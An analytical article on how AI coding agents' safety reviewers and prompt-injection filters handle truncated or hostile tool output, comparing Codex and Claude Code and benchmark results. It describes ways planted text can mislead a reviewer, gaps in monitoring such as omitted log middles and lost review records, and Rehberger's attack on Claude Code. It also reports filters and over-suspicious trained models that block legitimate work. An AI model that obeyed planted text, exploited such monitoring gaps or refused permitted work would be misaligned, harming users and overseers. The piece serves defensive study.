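OpenAI tells the reviewer not to assume that omitted text was harmless: "missing context should make you more cautious, not less." It also tells the reviewer to treat the whole history as evidence and to ignore any instructions there meant to influence its decision. An attacker could imitate the omission marker in a log, but this would give the reviewer a reason to be stricter. The reviewer might then block legitimate work, but the forgery shouldn't help a harmful action get through.

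The model determines how much stricter the reviewer becomes. The code has no rule such as "deny any action if more than half of the relevant result is missing". The test that runs a complete review uses a prepared answer in place of the model's, so it checks the layout of the request but not how a marker affects the decision.

The reviewer can also look for missing information itself. It has read-only access to the developer's files, so in the build case it could open the saved log and search the middle. In principle, it could also decode the encoded string. But OpenAI says the reviewer rarely makes such checks, so most omitted text probably stays unread.

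Reading more of the file would also expose the reviewer to any hostile text in it. *Add guardian approval MVP* limits what a misled reviewer could do by preventing it from changing files or asking for more permissions. It also ignores the developer's rules about which commands may run, since a permissive rule could automatically approve the reviewer's commands. But a misled reviewer can still give the wrong answer, which may be enough for an attacker.

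The original version was stricter about failed reviews. The reviewer returned a risk score from 0 to 100, and the harness allowed actions that scored below 80. If the reviewer crashed, gave an unusable answer or took longer than 90 seconds, the harness failed closed by assigning a score of 100 and denying the action. However, it could still allow an action if the reviewer completed its review using a heavily shortened history.

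OpenAI now reports review timeouts separately from denials, and the harness tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show that the action was unsafe. After a denial, the agent must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the current turn.

In Codex, a user who knows something the reviewer couldn't see can approve one retry of a denied action. Codex adds this approval to the reviewer's context and reviews the action again. The reviewer can still refuse if its policy doesn't allow the user to override that kind of denial.

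### When the history disappeared

Because of the rule about keeping every user message, the original code unintentionally discarded the whole history when those messages alone exceeded the 10,000-token budget. This included the tool entries, which had a separate budget. Five user messages at the 2,000-token limit were enough, because their short labels pushed the total over 10,000. A developer could easily reach that by pasting several long error reports into the conversation.

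*fix(guardian): don't throw away transcript when over budget* (Lin, 2026) gives an example in which the reviewer was asked to approve a network connection. It received only the destination, the fact that the sandbox had blocked the connection, and a placeholder indicating that the history had been left out, so it had no evidence left to base a decision on.

Lin's fix of 7 April 2026 keeps a small selection instead. In the example, the reviewer now sees the user's request to investigate failed uploads, a later message allowing another attempt with network access, the upload command and its result. Six entries in between are still missing, with a note that some were omitted. The permission to try again, which the placeholder had hidden, is probably the most useful item for this decision.

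The reviewer could also lose its own past decisions. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, explains that later reviews send only what is new since the last one, so the reviewer depends on earlier reviews for the rest. It receives the full transcript again after compaction, in which the harness replaces older conversation with a summary. But according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.153.0*, compaction, restarting a session or branching off a copy of it could erase the record of earlier reviews. The reviewer might then reconsider an action it had already refused, with no record of the refusal. Version 0.153.0, released on 3 September 2026, preserves the record in all three cases.

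OpenAI has continued to change what the reviewer sees. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a change in version 0.170.0, dated 18 November 2026, that reserves part of the reviewer's context for selected results of code the agent has run. The notes don't give the size of this reserved part. The March limits describe the original design and may no longer apply.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

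Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer's decisions with those of OpenAI staff. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. It may have been right to block some of the other 0.9%, since people who approve nearly everything will sometimes approve a dangerous action.

Trębacz and colleagues tested security mainly on synthetic cases. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overeager actions. For actions caused by prompt injection, it missed 0.7% when they counted only running code from elsewhere, stealing secrets and uploading data, and 9.8% when they counted every category, including destructive deletions and tampering with data. They say that most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block. That may be a fair judgement, but the result then depends heavily on which attacks count as serious.

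The reviewer caught 96.1% of cases on the hard version of another test, MonitoringBench. A case counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in the run, so the figure doesn't show whether the rejection would have come before the damage.

The two companies' results look comparable at first:

| Measure | Claude Code auto mode | Codex auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or user-approved actions blocked | 0.4% of real tool calls | 0.9% of real requests to leave the sandbox |
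| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Data theft or injected actions missed | 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data out | 0.7% in three categories, 9.8% in all |

The companies' results can't show which reviewer is better, because each company chose its own cases and judged its own product. Anthropic took its overeager actions from real sessions, while OpenAI generated its set. The reviewers also receive different actions, because the Codex sandbox lets most actions run without a request for review. Trębacz and colleagues used GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and report that stronger models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions.

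Neither company has published error rates for different amounts of missing text. A simple experiment would be to have the Codex reviewer judge the same proposed actions with 1,000, 4,000 or 16,000 tokens of each relevant result. The small budget would be reasonable if the error rates hardly changed, but if they rose sharply as the text got shorter, the averages above would be misleading for agents that read long logs.

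### How the two reviewers fail

| Information | Claude Code's reviewer | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes, shortened if necessary |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | Recent ones, shortened if necessary |
| Tool results | No | Recent ones, shortened if necessary |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Recent ones, shortened if necessary |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |

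When a user asks to cancel "my job", the Codex reviewer can use the search result to check who owns the job, and can approve the cancellation if the user is named as the owner. Claude Code's reviewer doesn't see the result, so it has to refuse or risk approving the cancellation of someone else's job. Codex loses this advantage if the search returned a long list and the owner's name was in the omitted middle.

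Claude Code's reviewer has the advantage when the tool result contains planted text. Suppose a line in the build log falsely claims that company policy requires the agent to upload failed logs to a certain address. The Codex reviewer may read the same claim as the agent and accept it, even though its instructions call the log untrusted. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Claude Code's reviewer sees an upload that the user never requested, without the claim that could make it look legitimate.

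The agent could also persuade Codex's reviewer, because the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and the reason the agent gives for a request. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks* (2026), another early change to the code, slightly reduced the weight of that reason. When the agent retried an action, the harness stopped presenting the agent's reason as background and instead gave the actual cause of the retry, such as a blocked connection. The description of the action still included the agent's reason.

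Neither Claude Code nor Codex calls its reviewer when a misled agent writes a faulty fix inside the project or gives the developer a wrong diagnosis. In Claude Code, the probe might still flag the text that misled the agent, if the probe scanned that text. Codex's auto-review has no equivalent check for ordinary work inside the sandbox.

In August 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack on Claude Code by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, shortly after Anthropic had made auto mode the default. Rehberger claimed that the attack got the agent to run harmful code in 80% of attempts. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a typical prompt injection, since the agent never followed instructions planted in the material it read. A probe that looks for such instructions might therefore have found nothing, even if it had scanned all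 of that material.

In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but the reviewer blocked the command. This may be because the reviewer did not have the tool results in which the agent had seen signs of the attack. The reviewer saw only an attempt to shut down a program that the user had never mentioned.

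## What does screening cost the task, and when is withholding worth it?

In a few of Rehberger's runs, a safety check stopped an agent from limiting the damage of an attack. More often, a check leaves the user's task unfinished because the harness removed something the agent needed. Two groups of researchers have measured that loss when the harness replaces a whole flagged result with a notice, which is a common but blunt response.

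### The price of a replaced result

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life. Alice's email about the light bulb, which AgentWatcher's monitor wrongly flagged as an attack, comes from this benchmark. Every task contains at least one harmless instruction from outside that the agent must follow, such as a bank's request to enter a code it has just emailed. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

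Attacks appear only where an outsider could plausibly add text. On a web page, for example, the planted text sits in an advertisement, while the rest of the page may hold the download link the user wants. Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attacker goals to get 560 attacked runs.

One of the defences they tested was Prompt Guard 2. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) uses and describes the same arrangement. The classifier scores each new tool result, and the harness replaces any flagged result in full with "Data omitted because a prompt injection was detected". The agent doesn't learn what is missing or how to get it back.

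Each cell in the table shows the percentage without the filter, then the percentage with it, both averaged over the three groups of tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 46.7 → 30.0 | 35.7 → 13.7 | 50.0 → 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 → 60.0 | 55.5 → 20.8 | 37.8 → 27.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.0 → 65.0 | 64.8 → 33.9 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
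| GPT-5.1 | 61.7 → 55.0 | 50.0 → 22.3 | 5.0 → 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.0 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 11.2 | 37.6 → 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 → 58.3 | 57.0 → 17.2 | 20.6 → 14.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0 → 56.7 | 55.4 → 27.7 | 11.9 → 8.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 → 70.0 | 70.7 → 41.4 | 0.9 → 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | – → 48.3 | 54.2 → 30.2 | 11.7 → 5.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 23.3 → 15.0 | 10.7 → 10.5 | 22.7 → 22.0 |
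| Qwen3-Coder | 18.3 → 23.3 | 15.8 → 8.1 | 14.6 → 12.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0 → 8.3 | 6.2 → 6.4 | 11.9 → 11.1 |

The dash replaces a figure that looks like a copying error, since Kimi-K2.5's published results without an attack or a filter match Claude Sonnet 4.5's in all three groups.

Without an attack, the filter made little difference. Each of those figures comes from 60 tasks, so one task is 1.7 percentage points, and most of the changes were gains or losses of five tasks or fewer. GPT-4o mini lost ten tasks, though part of that loss may be due to chance. Under attack, the filter cut average completion across the twelve models by about half, from 41.7% to 20.3%, but reduced attack success only from 18.7% to 13.1%.

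Dhouib and colleagues found the same pattern on three other models, and on AgentDojo as well as AgentDyn:

| Model and benchmark | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDojo | 84.5 → 84.5 | 64.0 → 42.9 | 39.5 → 16.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B, AgentDyn | 61.7 → 60.0 | 55.5 → 34.1 | 53.4 → 37.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDojo | 48.5 → 49.5 | 39.9 → 35.2 | 11.7 → 5.7 |
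| Nemotron-3-Nano, AgentDyn | 25.0 → 25.0 | 19.6 → 15.7 | 17.6 → 12.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDojo | 88.7 → 88.7 | 80.0 → 58.6 | 5.8 → 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, AgentDyn | 66.7 → 66.7 | 64.8 → 47.7 | 4.2 → 3.3 |

Gemma and Qwen each scored the same with and without Prompt Guard 2 on five tool-use benchmarks that contain no attacks, so the filter probably flagged nothing that mattered to the tasks.

Detectors with more false alarms reduce task completion far more. With PIGuard as the filter, GPT-4o completed only six of AgentDyn's 60 tasks when there was no attack, and with a ProtectAI classifier it completed none. Li and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' failure to tell helpful instructions from hostile ones. Attacks succeeded only 1.7% and 0.9% of the time, respectively, mostly because the agent could do so little. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which fixes the agent's steps in advance,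 but it completed no tasks with any of the twelve models.

### Why a correct alarm is expensive

Most of the reduction in task performance from Prompt Guard 2 came from correct alarms. The flagged tool results contained both hostile text and information the task needed, and the harness discarded the entire result. Even a detector that made no errors would cause this problem if the harness handled its alarms the same way.

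GPT-4o mini shows the link most clearly. Converted from percentages to numbers of runs, its results under attack were:

| Tasks | Attacked runs | Tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 180 | 63 → 22 | 52 → 11 |
| GitHub | 180 | 82 → 7 | 74 → 0 |
| Daily life | 200 | 53 → 50 | 160 → 159 |

On GitHub tasks, the filter stopped every attack but also prevented nearly all of the work. On daily-life tasks, it stopped one attack in 160 and barely affected the work, presumably because it missed most of the planted text. The overall averages of 28.5% and 13.7% don't reflect either result. In total, the filter prevented 116 attacks and reduced the number of completed tasks by 119, or about one task lost per attack prevented.

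That trade-off may be worthwhile, depending on the attack. It is much worse for models that resist planted instructions without a filter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 399 of the 560 attacked runs without the filter and 239 with it, a loss of 160, while successful attacks fell from five to four.

The filter also makes it easy for attackers to disrupt work, as does withholding a whole log because of one unreadable string. If an attacker puts an obvious injection in a page, the filter removes the page, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 would usually have ignored the injection and finished the task.

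These attacks may make the newer models look more secure than they are. Li and colleagues used a published template by default, and they suspect that developers have trained recent models to resist it. When they designed attacks to fit each scenario, the success rate rose from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.4% to 2.1% on GPT-5-mini. They also instructed the agents not to ask users for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask and left the task unfinished. A real system might let agents ask, which would prevent some attacks and delay some work.

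Much of the loss might be avoidable with a gentler response using the same detector, such as deleting only the advertisement or telling the agent how to request the rest of the page. Neither comparison included such a response.

### Leaving the text in place

The alternative that Dhouib and colleagues propose is to let the agent read everything and train it to behave as if the planted text were not there. Their method, RAISED, needs two copies of the same model and works in four steps:

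1. A frozen copy invents small tasks with working tools. In many of them, a tool result contains legitimate guidance that the agent must follow.
2. The frozen copy solves the tasks, and the software keeps the runs that pass an automatic check.
3. The frozen copy writes hostile instructions and chooses where to put them in selected tool results.
4. A second copy reads either the clean or the attacked version of each run, and learns to predict the same next tokens that the frozen copy predicted on the clean version.

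The training minimises

loss = Σᵢ D(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ).

Here, qᵢ is the frozen copy's probability distribution for token i given the clean text, and pᵢ is the second copy's distribution given either version. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Because the target qᵢ never changes, training does not push the model to treat tool results in general as suspicious.

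On AgentDojo, RAISED reduced attack success on Gemma from 39.5% to 1.0% and increased task completion under attack from 64.0% to 80.5%. Without an attack, it lowered completion by one percentage point. Prompt Guard 2 reduced completion under attack to 42.9%. On AgentDyn, RAISED reduced attack success from 53.4% to 1.6%, and completion under attack stayed at 55.5%.

Other kinds of training do make models too suspicious. In one example, a user asks for a password change, and a tool emails a verification code. The original model reads the code and finishes the job. A model trained with SecAlign++, an earlier method, asks the user for the code, although the harness has not withheld the email and the model could read it itself. On AgentDyn without attacks, SecAlign++ lowered Gemma's task completion rate from 61.7% to 45.6%. Training Nemotron with it for twice as long reduced the attack success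 rate on AgentDojo from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a set of short programming problems fell from 64.6 to 13.4.

Marking outside text had less predictable effects. Dhouib and colleagues put delimiters around every tool result and told the model not to follow instructions inside them. On AgentDojo, this cut attack success on Qwen from 5.8% to 0.9% and slightly raised task completion, but on Gemma it raised attack success from 39.5% to 43.9%. A developer who wants to pass unchecked text with a warning would have to test the warning on the model they use.

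The results for RAISED come from attacks written without knowledge of the defended model. Dhouib and colleagues also tried a program that learns to attack a particular model. For most combinations of model and defence, it never received any reward to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence that a skilled attacker would fail too. RAISED also requires access to the model's weights, which a developer who rents a model doesn't have.

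### Harmless text that looks encoded

AgentDyn's web pages and emails are mostly readable, so the results above give little idea of what it costs to block harmless encoded text.

Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that base64 strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes can trigger Claude Sonnet 4.5's filters, because encoded text resembles the tricks people use to disguise forbidden requests. A build log may contain dozens of commit hashes, which identify versions of a project's code.

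These filters look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the screeners discussed so far look for instructions planted to mislead an agent. A developer may reasonably accept many more false alarms to catch such help than to stop a misdirected email. The page gives no false positive rate and covers only Sonnet 4.5, whose filters Anthropic was still refining, so it is weak evidence about later models and no evidence about how often an injection screener would flag a hash.

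Anthropic's advice leaves the user to deal with a false alarm by adding an explanation around the encoded text, rephrasing the message or continuing with an older model. A person in a chat can do any of these in a minute. An agent that finds a hash in a build log at night can't rewrite the log, and if the harness has no rule for this case, the task waits until someone can step in the next morning.

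### Comparing expected losses

A developer has to weigh such losses against the harm that unread text might do. For each unchecked part of a tool result, five quantities matter:

- p, the chance that the part is hostile
- q, the chance that hostile text in it then causes harm
- L, the loss if it does
- w, the chance that the task needs the part
- V, the value of the finished task

If the harness passes the part on, the expected harm is p × q × L. If it withholds the part, the agent fails whenever it needed it, and the expected loss is w × V. The harness should therefore withhold the part when

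p × q × L > w × V.

As an invented example, suppose q is 0.05, the task is worth $20, and the agent needs the unread part 30% of the time. Withholding that part then costs 0.3 × $20 = $6 on average.

| Unread part of | p | L | Expected harm if passed | Expected loss if withheld | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An internal log | 0.0001 | $100,000 | $0.50 | $6 | Pass |
| A public web page | 0.01 | $100,000 | $50 | $6 | Withhold |
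| The same page, with the agent in a sandbox | 0.01 | $1,000 | $0.50 | $6 | Pass |

Using a sandbox reverses the decision without further inspection of the page, provided the agent can still finish the task there. If the task needs a network connection that the sandbox blocks, the developer still loses the $20.

Solving for p gives the break-even point:

p* = (w × V) / (q × L).

With the invented numbers, p* is 0.0012 (about one in 830) without the sandbox and 0.12 with it. A developer who can't estimate p exactly may still be confident that it is well below or well above p*.

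The rule applies to each part separately. In the internal log, the agent might need a long encoded string only 2% of the time. Withholding the string costs $0.40, slightly less than the $0.50 of expected harm at the same p, so the harness should remove the string and pass on the rest. But if the user had asked which version of the code broke the build, and the string was a commit hash, w would be close to 1.

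Measurements can replace some of the invented values. For unread text, q is the chance that the agent obeys the text multiplied by the chance that action review then allows the resulting action. Li and colleagues' scenario-specific attacks succeeded between 2.1% and 5.6% of the time on three models from 2025, without action review, so 0.05 is a plausible value of q for such agents. That value is far too low for GPT-4o, which obeyed even the standard template 37.8% of the time.

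Their results also suggest that w can be much higher than 0.3. On the GitHub tasks, GPT-4o mini lost 91% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed under attack. That figure reflects a benchmark that often puts the attack next to information the agent needs, but an attacker who wants the agent to read the planted text would put it there too.

### Paying for another check

The harness may have a third option, which is to spend more on reading the part. A larger model might handle the length, or a decoder might open the string. Suppose this check costs c, catches a share s of attacks and wrongly flags a share f of harmless text, and the harness withholds whatever it flags. Ignoring the small loss of work when it flags a real attack, the expected cost is

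c + (1 − s) × p × q × L + f × w × V.

Li and colleagues report no figures for delay or computing cost, but measurements from other systems give a rough idea. AgentWatcher took 8.2 seconds per check, and if a developer paid $100 an hour waits for the answer, that delay costs $0.23. Horizon-Labs, a different detector, caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's injections at a 1% false positive rate. Combining the two gives these expected costs per part:

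| p | Pass | Check | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | $0.50 | $0.38 | $6 |
| 0.002 | $10 | $2.07 | $6 |
| 0.01 | $50 | $9.19 | $6 |

Checking is the best option when between about one part in 14,000 and one in 160 is hostile. Below that range, the delay isn't worth it. Above it, the 18% of attacks that the check misses do more harm than the work lost by withholding. When one part in 100 is hostile (p = 0.01), the check would have to catch at least 89% of attacks to beat withholding.

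The $0.23 figure also depends on someone waiting for the agent. If the agent works overnight, the delay may cost almost nothing, which leaves only the expense of computing time. A probe adds very little computing time, while a rewriter such as the Sanitizer adds much more.

### When p is a guess

The chance of an attack is hard to measure, especially in content that nobody can read. A developer could have people examine a sample of the unread parts and count the attacks. Rahman and Kim's formula for trials with no failures gives the sample size needed. The reviewers would have to find no attacks in about 3,200 parts to conclude that p is below 0.0012, and none in about 38,400 to support the figure of 0.0001 for the internal log. Strings that they can't decode would not count toward either total.

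Because expected harm is proportional to p, a developer who is unsure of p should use the average of its plausible values, weighted by their probabilities, instead of the most likely value. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 0.0001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.02, because outsiders may have found a way to write to the log. The average is 0.0021, which raises expected harm from $0.50 to about $10. Under the rule, the developer should therefore withhold the log, even though they are fairly sure it is safe.

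### When rare disasters dominate

The loss L is also an average, and a few terrible cases can make up most of it. If 99% of successful attacks cost $1,000 and 1% cost $10 million, the average is about $101,000, nearly all of it from the rare disasters. A company that had suffered 100 such attacks would still have a 37% chance of having seen no disasters. In that case, it would estimate L at $1,000 from its records and, following the rule, pass unread web pages.

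Comparing averages can mislead even when the averages are correct. A $10 million loss might close a small company, which couldn't offset it with thousands of finished tasks worth $20 each. For harms that large, a fixed limit makes more sense than comparing averages. For example, the harness could withhold the relevant credentials from any agent that has received unchecked text, whatever the task is worth.

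The rule also assumes that an agent without the missing part fails harmlessly. If the agent guesses and makes the wrong repair, withholding does harm beyond the lost V, and a developer should add that harm to the right-hand side.

### When attackers respond to the policy

The rule's most serious weakness is that it treats p as fixed. Attackers place text where they expect an agent to read it unchecked, so p depends on what the harness does. If a company lets the middle of every long log through because attacks there are rare, the middle becomes a good place to attack. Once p rises to 0.01, a company following the rule withholds the middle. Attackers then move elsewhere, p falls, and the company lets the middle through again.

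Withholding parts at random might seem to break the cycle. Suppose an attacker spends k on each attempt and gains G when it succeeds, and the harness withholds a random share r of the unread parts. An attempt pays off as long as

(1 − r) × q × G > k.

If q is 0.05, G is $10,000 and an attempt costs $1, the harness would have to withhold more than 99.8% of the parts to make the attack unprofitable. Planting text is usually too cheap for random withholding to deter attackers. Reducing what an attacker can gain works better. In this example, if a sandbox or narrower credentials cut G to $20, the attacker no longer makes a profit even when the harness withholds nothing.

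The rule should therefore use the p that would apply after attackers had learned the policy. For a log that only the company's own programs can write to, that may be close to today's rate. The build log is different because outsiders wrote part of it. Finding no attacks in last year's logs shows only how often outsiders attacked under last year's policy, when the harness may not yet have been passing the unread middle to an agent.
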